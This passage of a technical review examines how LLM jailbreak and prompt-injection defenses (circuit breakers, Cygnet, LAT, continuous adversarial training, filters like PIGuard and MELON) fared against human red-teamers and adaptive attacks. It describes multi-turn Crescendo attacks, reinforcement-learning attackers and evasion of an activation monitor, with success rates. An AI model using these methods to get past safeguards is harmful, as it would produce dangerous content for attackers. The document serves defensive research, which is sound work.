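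Part of that gap comes from weak automated attacks, which Li and colleagues ran with default settings and didn't adapt to each defense. Geisler and colleagues later reached a 23% success rate on the rerouted Llama-3 with single messages by giving GCG a better target. That is still less than half the human attackers' rate, though the two tests used different numbers of tries.

The study has no score for human attacks on the undefended Llama-3, so we can't tell from it how much protection any of the defenses gave. One red-teamer who knew the undefended model thought LAT was only slightly harder to break.

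The red-teamers' comments suggest one reason why rerouting did best. They described a model that produced gibberish when certain terms came up and couldn't recover, so they lost time restarting the conversation. One reported that a harmless general question about medicine could trigger the gibberish. These reports fit the rerouted model's high refusal rate on OR-Bench and suggest that some of what helped rerouting resist human attackers also made the model less useful to ordinary users.

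Li and colleagues also tested RMU, an earlier method on which Zou and colleagues built rerouting. RMU changes a model's internal representations to make it lose hazardous technical knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical training in the subject and struggled with the 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped the experiment after 240 total hours of work. On 43 questions, the red-teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the combined rate of the six automated attacks.

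### Cygnet under outside testing

Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% attack success rate for Cygnet in nine of ten conditions. Li and colleagues attacked it through Gray Swan's API, with the company's permission, between July 27 and August 7, 2024, and obtained harmful answers to 169 of the 240 requests.

Cygnet detects harmful content and, in Gray Swan's chat window, ends the conversation. The API let red-teamers continue after this detection triggered. Li and colleagues left those later successes out of the 70.4% figure. Including them adds 17 successful requests and raises the ASR to 77.5%.

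Cygnet did at least as well as plain rerouting on every automated attack that Zou and colleagues ran, but human red-teamers broke it more often. The red-teamers varied in skill and the pool changed during the study, which could account for some of the 19-point difference. Several of them called Cygnet hard to break, and their successful attacks took longer on average against Cygnet than against rerouting. Even so, the automated scores poorly predicted how the two models would rank against people.

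Li and colleagues sent their results to the defenses' developers before publishing them. They thank Andy Zou, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks, three of the researchers behind circuit breakers, for assistance and feedback. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed an automated testing tool, a monitor for deployed models and a red-teaming platform as products, but not Cygnet. The omission isn't evidence about Cygnet's robustness, because a company can stop promoting a product for many reasons.

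### How far the single-turn limit excuses the result

Zou and colleagues trained rerouting on short exchanges and limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Under the rule that a break must stay within the defense's stated threat model, the 51.7% attack success rate that humans achieved over several turns doesn't show that the 3.8% average Zou and colleagues reported was wrong.

The human data give that figure some support. Across all the defenses, 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. If the share was the same for rerouting, people broke it with a single message on about 4% of requests. This is a lower bound, since nobody had asked them to succeed in one message.

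But the limit appears only in the circuit-breaker paper's conclusion. The introduction calls the method "attack-agnostic", because the representation behind a harmful output is supposed to be the same whatever attack elicits it. That argument doesn't depend on the number of turns, so if it were right, the defense should interrupt a harmful answer in the fifth turn as reliably as in the first.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked at why rerouting doesn't stop multi-turn jailbreaks. They used Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful request gradually over a conversation. An automated version made 20 attempts at each of ten requests that both the original and the rerouted Llama-3 refuse when asked directly. It succeeded 54.2% of the time on the rerouted model, only slightly less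 often than on the original. The human study lacked this comparison with the original model. The comparison covers only one attack, but it suggests that rerouting gave little protection against it.

They then examined five successful conversations they had carried out and checked by hand. The rerouted model's representations of the final harmful answer lay mostly among those of harmless text. When the same answer followed a direct request instead, its representations moved toward those of harmful text, so the difference came from the context.

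As more of the conversation was included in the model's context, the final answer looked less harmful in its representations, usually with a sharp drop from one turn to two. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put each whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message, the representations were almost unchanged and the attack generally still worked. They don't consider this a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation. But it does meet the definition of a single-turn attack, so the single-turn limit looks more like a description of the tests than a natural boundary of the method. This test covered only five conversations, so we can't say how often this happens.

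Rerouting did better in a later test. *D-Judge* (2026) reports results for five automated multi-turn attacks on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, using HarmBench requests. The attacks succeeded on 12.9% to 23.4% of requests, with an average of 17.0%. An attacker who could try all five would succeed on at least 23.4%. The paper's own defense rewrites the model's answers, without changing their meaning, to mislead the automatic judge that guides such attacks. Adding it to circuit breakers lowered the average success rate to 3.0%. It would probably help less against human attackers, who read the answers themselves.

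Crescendo, one of the five attacks, succeeded 18.9% of the time, about a third of the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. *MT-JailBench* (2026) explains why such figures are hard to compare. The result of a multi-turn attack depends not only on the messages but also on the number of turns, the rules for retrying and changing direction, and the judge. A higher success rate may just reflect a larger search budget. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed ten turns and ten retries, chose their own requests, and found that their automatic judge sometimes disagreed with their definition of success.

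Across these results, the multi-turn ASR of the rerouted Llama-3 ranges from about 13% to 54%, depending on the attack and how hard the attacker tries. Li and colleagues suggest that developers hadn't considered multi-turn attackers in training, which a developer could correct by adding longer conversations to the training data. The multi-turn results alone can't rule out that rerouting trained this way would do much better.

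### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a re-test of twelve defenses. Two of them, circuit breakers and RPO, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email.

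Three of the defenses (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add to or rearrange the text around the model's input. Another three (circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that flag suspicious text, while Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. Of the twelve, only circuit breakers work by changing internal representations, so most of the study is evidence about how developers test defenses, and little of it concerns the idea behind rerouting.

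The researchers chose from four families of attack for each defense:

- **Gradient-based:** a search over tokens guided by the model's gradients. They used this only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores. For each request it had 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 attempts.
- **Evolutionary search:** a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
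- **Human:** a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They tested eight of the defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model uses tools such as email. The fixed attack in the table is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo. All figures are percentages except the number of queries, which is the median for scenarios where the search succeeded. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro for every defense except MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained version of Llama-3.3 70B.

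| Defense | Fixed attack | Search attack | Queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5 | 96 | 37 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
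| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 |

Among the remaining four defenses, RPO failed against 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of the gradient attacks, and StruQ failed in every case tested. With Data Sentinel in place, the attacker got the model to do a different task from the one its user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

Some of these figures don't support the paper's bleakest conclusions. PIGuard reduced the search attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, though it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. On a different model, GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. Spotlighting is based on prompting, and Nasr and colleagues write that such defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. The search was run only once per scenario,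 and its results vary a lot from run to run, so the true improvement could be smaller.

### The result for circuit breakers

The reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100% ASR against circuit breakers on HarmBench. Nasr and colleagues don't say whether they attacked the rerouted Llama-3 or Mistral model. Zou and colleagues had reported average ASRs of 3.8% for the Llama-3 model and 9.8% for the Mistral model.

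The attack was adaptive, because the attacking model received the method section of the circuit-breaker paper, but it didn't use the defended model's gradients. After each attempt, the attacker received the defended model's answer and a score, which combined a HarmBench judge's rating with the probability that the defended model gave to a chosen harmful text. Training then changed the attacker's weights to favor messages that scored well. The attacker could have learned to fool the judge without obtaining anything harmful, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

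As they describe the procedure, each attempt starts a new conversation, so the single-turn limit doesn't excuse this result. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, is similar but doesn't retrain the attacking model. It had succeeded on 7.5% of requests against the rerouted Llama-3.

Like the 100% from the embedding re-test, this figure counts the best of many attempts. We can conclude that rerouting doesn't stop a determined attacker who sends single messages. Nasr and colleagues give no result for the same attack on an undefended model, so we can't tell how much harder rerouting makes the attacker's work.

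Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training against a fixed set of attacks, and image researchers had already found that such training doesn't generalize to new attacks. This explanation fits StruQ better than circuit breakers, since Zou and colleagues used fixed attacks only to choose the method's settings, not to train the model. The 100% result shows that rerouting failed but doesn't establish the cause.

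### What fixed test sets miss

GPT-5 Mini illustrates their broader complaint. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against the undefended model 0% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 75%. A developer who added a useless defense to this model and ran only the fixed attack would get a perfect score.

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why testing against a fixed set of attacks is misleading. The sets are small, so developers can easily fit a defense to them, often without meaning to. Real attackers also aren't limited to published attacks. They report that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They consider current practice worse in one respect than it was in image classification a decade ago, because developers who run an optimization attack usually use a generic one without adapting it to their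 defense.

The researchers who ran the 2025 re-test don't want their own attacks to become the next fixed test. A defense that withstands those attacks could still fail against people. In the 29 scenarios that were tried by both the human contestants and the search attack, the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors people because it counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

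### What a real attacker would need

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken and deliberately disregarded the resources required. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't provide real security. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but it doesn't establish who could carry out these attacks.

The search attack's median first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 50 queries under every defense, and the attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. An ordinary user could send that many messages, unless the provider noticed the failed attempts and closed the account.

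The attack on circuit breakers requires more of the attacker, who must be able to train a language model that has no safety training of its own and must have the defended model's output probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. The 100% ASR therefore applies more directly to models with public weights, or to a developer's own tests, than to attacks through a chat service.

Human attackers don't need any of this. They need skill, and each success against rerouting took them about 14 minutes on average. Li and colleagues note that a criminal would usually want a few harmful answers rather than 240, and could take more than half an hour over each. They also let attackers send any number of messages, and suggest that future defenses might set a limit.

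Such limits would matter most if a defense greatly increased the number of attempts an attacker needs. In one contest scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions (about one in nine) succeeded without a defense and 0.4% (one in 250) succeeded with MELON. A provider that closes accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages could therefore stop many attackers if it used MELON, but few if it had no defense. These rates are rough, because contestants differed in skill and kept refining attacks that already worked. In another scenario, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues measured how many extra attempts an attacker needs against rerouting.

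## Adversarial training on internal activations and later representation-level defenses

Adversarial training is the main defense for image classifiers that held up when other researchers re-tested it. In 2024, around when circuit breakers appeared, two research teams adapted it to language models. During training, they attacked the model's embeddings or hidden activations instead of its input text.

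### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most for image $x$ with label $y$. The developer solves the outer problem by adjusting the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the image with that change. Suppose the loss on a photograph is 0.1 before any change and 2.0 after the worst permitted change. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to lower the 2.0, rather than the 0.1 that ordinary training would lower.

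Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers run a few steps of PGD and train on the result. Ten steps add ten gradient computations to each weight update. This training also doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss the worst point. But it adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass, so an adaptive attack would mostly consist of a better search.

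### Scores on CIFAR-10 today

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 later models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with AutoAttack. The best one correctly classifies 75.28% of images attacked at the same budget and 93.6% of unaltered images.

The top entry combines adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024), a step applied after training that blocks small variations around a feature's average value. Within that range the output doesn't change, so the gradient is zero, much as it is for the quantizer in bit-depth reduction. That is a reason to test the added step with an adaptive attack, but the evidence for adversarial training depends little on this step. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu,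 Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images with adversarial training alone.

More training data explains much of the progress. Wu and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A smaller network they trained only on the original CIFAR-10 photographs had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Training with nine synthetic images for every real one raised that to 73.8%, and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 77.2% to 94.4%.

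The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on the comparison. The best standard classifier is right 99.5% of the time, 5.9 points more than the leaderboard's top entry. It misclassifies one image in 200, compared with about one in 16 for the robust model. Some of that gap comes from different network designs. Across the leaderboard, Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.6 points against standard networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average loss is 17.5 points.

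Attackers still succeed on about a quarter of images, and more computing power is unlikely to close the gap with human performance soon. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that doing so would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors, even with unlimited data. People score only about 90% on these altered images, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its original label.

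In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher score, 76.63%, for a randomized defense without adversarial training. The attack averaged over 20 random draws, as EOT requires. It was a version of AutoAttack made for randomized defenses, so the score isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. Given how earlier randomized defenses fared, the result needs an independent re-test.

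### Attacking the embeddings during training

The obvious way to transfer adversarial training to language models is to run a text attack in the inner step. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GCG to make R2D2, but GCG has to try thousands of candidate texts for each example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced GCG with an embedding attack, in a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT).

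For a harmful request $x$, CAT's training data contains a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The inner step looks for small changes to the request's embeddings that make the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^t)\right)$$

Here $f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer after the change. The attack takes ten steps. It may change every token's vector, but by no more than a distance $\epsilon$, which the researchers set relative to the average length of a token's vector. For Mistral and Llama-2, $\epsilon$ was 0.05, or 5% of that length. (The paper gives conflicting values for two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3.)

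The outer step then trains the model to behave safely despite the change:

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term makes the safe answer more likely, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests. The second term has no natural limit, since a probability can always get closer to zero. In early experiments it dominated training, and models stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers added a cutoff beyond which further reductions in the probability have almost no effect on the loss.

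A variant called CAPO does not use the ordinary requests. It compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's, and its target is a fixed improvement instead of an unlimited one. For Gemma and Phi-3, the target is to multiply the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

CAPO and CAT take far less compute to train than R2D2. Training took 165.6 million passes through the network for R2D2, about 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. On the same processor, one weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either CAPO or CAT.

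### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for three text attacks not used in training, along with the MT-Bench score.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 7.39 |
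| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 5.81 |

Training on small changes to embeddings clearly helped against GCG, even though GCG adds new tokens rather than slightly changing embeddings. The improvement came from the attack in the inner step of training. Fine-tuning Gemma and Phi-3 on a similar objective without that attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40.

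Protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, was much less consistent. CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged on Phi-3 and lowered it only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3, but with 40 requests the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The training that produced these gains also lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with less than 0.1 for rerouting. The CAT version of Phi-3 answered only 65% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, down from 97.5%, and R2D2 answered 42.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2 would refuse a command but accept the same request phrased more politely, whether or not it was harmful. The harmful training examples were mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to recognize a style of writing. This resembles the detector that picked up gray specks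 around handwritten digits.

The researchers did run one check that the original test of circuit breakers failed. They removed the bound on the embedding attack, and its loss fell to zero on every model, which they took as evidence that their training hadn't masked the gradients. Schwinn and Geisler later used the same expectation, that an unbounded attack should succeed, to question the 9.6% reported for rerouting. They call adversarial training one of the few reliable defenses, though Schwinn had an interest in the question because he also helped develop CAT.

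The rest of the evaluation was less demanding. One of the other attacks, which has "adaptive" in its name, had a 0% success rate on the CAT and CAPO versions of Phi-3, compared with 100% on the original. But the researchers ran it with its published commands, so it wasn't adaptive in the sense of being redesigned for these models.

### Attacking the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the input vectors to the hidden layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into a lower part $f_\theta$, which turns text into activations, and an upper part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into an answer. In simplified form, the two steps are

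$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \hat{y}\right), \qquad \min_\theta L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\right)$$

The attacker searches for a change to the activations that leads the model to the harmful answer $\hat{y}$. Training then teaches the model to give the safe answer $y$ despite that change. In the jailbreak experiments, the attack altered layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate bound on the size of the change at each layer. It changed the activations only at the positions of the request. The researchers chose the bounds by trying several values.

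Sheshadri and colleagues expected latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against attacks on its hidden activations, to help with unfamiliar inputs, because hidden layers represent text more abstractly than the input does. Their results for backdoors support this. A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. The researchers took five models with harmful backdoors and fine-tuned them without the triggers, and a separate model scored the answers for safety. On one of the five, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score with the trigger present from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding LAT raised it to 2.7, apparently because the search over activations had covered the trigger's effect.

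For jailbreaks, they combined LAT with CAT-style attacks on the embeddings. The table gives success rates in percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal training uses the same pairs of safe and harmful answers but no attacks.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
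| AutoPrompt (optimized tokens) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many sample dialogues | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone provided most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling. The attacks during training mattered most against PAIR, to which refusal training alone had made the model more vulnerable. The last column combines two kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks contributed. The combined training lowered the model's score by 2.5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by about a hundredth of the scale on MT-Bench.

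We can't compare these figures directly with those for rerouting, because Sheshadri and colleagues used a stricter judge for the table. When they switched to the HarmBench judge, GCG's measured success rate against the original Llama-3 rose from 19.7% to 59.6% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 54.0%.

Training required nine times as much computation as refusal training, whereas R2D2 required more than 6,500 times as much. In practice the saving was smaller, at about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2.

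None of the six attacks was designed to defeat LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues also attacked the Llama-3 model by hand and succeeded, though they found it relatively difficult. The professional red-teamers later succeeded on 75.4% of requests over several turns.

### Why robustness within a bound need not cover arbitrary text

For an image classifier, the bound used in training also limits the attacker, so training that succeeds within 8/255 meets the goal the developer set. For a language model, the bound is only a training device, because the attacker can write anything.

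The bound covers only a small part of what an attacker can do. Suppose a token's vector has length 1 and the training attack may move it by at most 0.05. Replacing that token with an unrelated one, whose vector has the same length and is at right angles to the first, moves it by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is 28 times the bound. An attacker who adds tokens departs even further from the training attack, which only moves existing vectors.

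The same gap can exist in the hidden layers. LAT covers activations close to those of the harmful requests in its training data, at the layers it perturbs. A jailbreak that builds up over five messages may produce activations far from these. A developer could record the activations that successful jailbreaks produce and measure how far they lie from those of the plain request. If most lie within LAT's perturbation bound, the failures come from poor training, but if most lie outside it, training harder within the same bound may not help.

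Raising the bound is the natural response, but it can make the model less useful. A large enough change to the activations can make the upper layers process a harmless request as a harmful one, so a model that learns to refuse such activations will also refuse some harmless text. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the settings of CAPO on Gemma, they got models ranging from very robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original but less robust.

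A fixed bound on hidden-layer perturbations also lets a network weaken the attack by enlarging its activations, as Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014. In the Llama-3 experiments, a penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's, but it applies to the output probabilities, so it doesn't directly stop the activations from growing.

Training against bounded perturbations gives some protection against text attacks, as the GCG results show. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) helps explain why. It analyzes a linear transformer, a simplified model, and derives a bound on its error under attacks on the original input. The bound gets tighter as the perturbations used in training get larger. It is unclear how far this result extends to full-size language models.

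The direct evidence is weaker than it looks. On versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 is what that correlation would give with only four data points. GCG's loss also measures how likely a model is to begin its response with a chosen opening, and Geisler and colleagues showed that this likelihood is a poor guide to whether the model will give a harmful answer.

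A bounded attack on activations doesn't simulate an attacker who can retrain the model. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to strengthen methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models, then repeatedly trained models with and without LAT on two examples of the removed material. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, so even with LAT, much of the knowledge was still there or easy to rebuild.

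### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*MixAT* (2025) combines bounded perturbations with real-text attacks, so the model is also trained on rewritten requests. This addresses the weakness that PAIR exposed in CAT. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO, so training on real text need not take as long as R2D2.

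The same paper describes a result in which training against adversarial suffixes can protect a model against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. Doubling the training length would then roughly quadruple the length the model can withstand. If this holds widely, developers can train on shorter attacks than the ones attackers will use. But the result concerns suffixes, and a conversation differs from the training attacks much more than a longer suffix does.

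The theoretical work on linear transformers led to another successor, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty derived from the theory to CAT's loss. Its developers tested it on six language models with six common jailbreak attacks. Testing a wide range of models makes the result less likely to be specific to one of them, but rerouting and LAT had also done well against fixed sets of common attacks before people designed attacks against them.

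Attacks designed for a particular monitor have also evaded defenses that only read activations. One of these defenses, JBShield, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) re-tested it and found rates of up to 53.4%.

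## Does a fixed representation of harm change the attacker's problem?

The re-tests show that attackers can still get harmful text out of a rerouted model. They don't show whether a better-trained version would stop them, and Zou and colleagues have an argument that it should. In outline:

1. A model can only write harmful text by passing through certain internal states.
2. Those states are the same whichever attack elicits the text.
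3. Training can cover those states, so that the model breaks off whenever it enters one.
4. The defender therefore doesn't need to foresee what an attacker will type.

They give two reasons for this. First, an attacker has to keep control of the answer over hundreds of tokens, and the defense can interrupt at any of them. Second, the defender has less to rule out. A classifier with 1,000 labels can mislabel a photograph of a cat in 999 ways, while rerouting only aims to prevent content that a model should never produce.

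### Whether harmful text needs a recognizable state

A fixed representation of harm changes the attacker's problem in one sense. A language model computes its next token from its activations, so two different answers must come from different activations somewhere in the network. But rerouting works only if harmful answers share features that harmless ones lack, and if those features are present at the layers that training targets.

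Most of the words in a dangerous set of instructions are ordinary. A model could in principle produce a phrase like "and then wait until" without representing what the instructions are for, since it only needs an internal state that makes those words likely. In practice, models do seem to represent the subject and purpose of a text, probably because this helps them predict it. If they didn't, rerouting would be unlikely to have lowered attack success rates. But those results only cover the answers that existing attacks produced, and an attacker can search for harmful answers that the model produces without representing their subject and purpose.

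### Whether the states depend on the attack

The state at any token depends on all the text before it, so the same sentence produces different states after a blunt request than after a long conversation. The claim that the states don't depend on the attack is therefore false if taken literally. The defense could still work if the part of the state it responds to stays the same when the attack changes.

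Results on translated requests give the claim some support. On Llama-3, rerouting cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 24.8% to 3.3% for requests in Mandarin and from 16.2% to 5.0% for requests in Guarani, an Indigenous South American language. Zou and colleagues describe no training text in either language, so the protection apparently extended to languages not covered in training.

A model's representation of harm may not stay fixed over a long conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the rerouted model represented the same harmful answer more like harmless text when it followed earlier turns.

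A larger test would be fairly easy to set up. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper use linear and nonlinear probes to predict from a prompt's representations whether a jailbreak will succeed. Researchers could similarly train a probe on the representations of harmful answers obtained with some attacks, then test it on harmful answers obtained with very different ones. If the representations don't depend on the attack, the probe should be about as accurate on the new attacks as on the old.

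### Whether training can cover the states

Zou and colleagues tested coverage themselves. They divided the harmful training text into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Each row of the table gives one model's ASR in percent, averaged over six attacks.

| Trained on | General harm | Misinformation | Illegal activity | Harassment | Cybercrime | Chemical and biological |
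|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| Misinformation | 23.1 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 41.3 |
| Illegal activity | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| Harassment | 20.8 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 80.1 | 28.0 | 36.3 | 4.4 | 51.2 |
| Chemical and biological | 32.9 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 1.6 |

On average, the models gave harmful answers to 2.8% of attacks when the training and test categories matched and 28.6% when they differed. The model trained on cybercrime gave harmful answers to 4.4% of attacks that asked about cybercrime, but to 80.1% of those that asked for misinformation.

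Narrow training may have given no protection in other categories. The undefended Llama-3 averaged 43% on the five of these attacks that also appear in the paper's main results. Outside their own categories, the cybercrime model averaged 49% and the chemical and biological model averaged 51%. The comparison is rough because the 43% covers all categories.

The low figures for matching categories support the argument, because none of the attacks appeared in the training text. Protection extended to new attacks within one kind of harm, but it carried over much less well between kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues say that robustness in a category largely depends on how close the training data is to it. If Llama-3 represented all harm in the same way, training on any one category would have protected the rest.

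The pattern is the same but milder on Mistral, with averages of 1.3% for matching categories and 11.1% for different ones. Broad training data also helps. The model trained on general harm averaged 9.2% on the other five categories for Llama-3 and 2.5% for Mistral. The full circuit-breaker set covers many kinds of harm, so the released models shouldn't have gaps as large as those in the table, but they could still have gaps for kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

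Commercial models are also protected unevenly, though by other defenses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gap to companies' dedicated work on the biological requests. This supports the idea that a narrow set of forbidden outputs is easier to defend, but the extra protection evidently didn't extend to other requests. Davies also reports that the institute eventually broke every system it tested.

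### A toy example

Training can fail to cover the harmful states even if the rest of the argument is right. Suppose a model's internal state is two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its output is harmful whenever $2a + b$ is at least 3. Harmful output then requires a state that meets this condition, and an attack affects the output only through the values of $a$ and $b$ it produces.

Suppose also that $a$ was above 1 in all the harmful training text and below 1 in all the harmless text. The model could then learn to reroute every state with $a$ above 1.

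| State | $a$ | $b$ | $2a+b$ | Harmful? | Rerouted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training text | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless training text | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | No | No |
| Answer found by an attacker | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| Harmless answer on a sensitive subject | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | No | Yes |

The rule makes no mistakes on the training text. But an attacker who reaches $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1.2$ gets a harmful answer, since $2 \times 0.9 + 1.2 = 3$. The defense does nothing because $a$ is below 1. The last row shows the opposite error, where the model refuses or cuts off a harmless answer.

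A developer who found the attacker's answer could add it to the training set. If a representation had only two numbers, a few such examples would bring the rule close to the true line. The real models have 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, and training lasts 150 steps of 16 examples each. Each example supplies one state for each token, but those states all come from the same short exchange. Zou and colleagues don't estimate how much of the harmful region their data covers.

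The toy example also shows that the variety of possible inputs still matters to the defender, because an attacker who can type anything has many ways to look for a harmful state that training missed.

### Many steps and many false alarms

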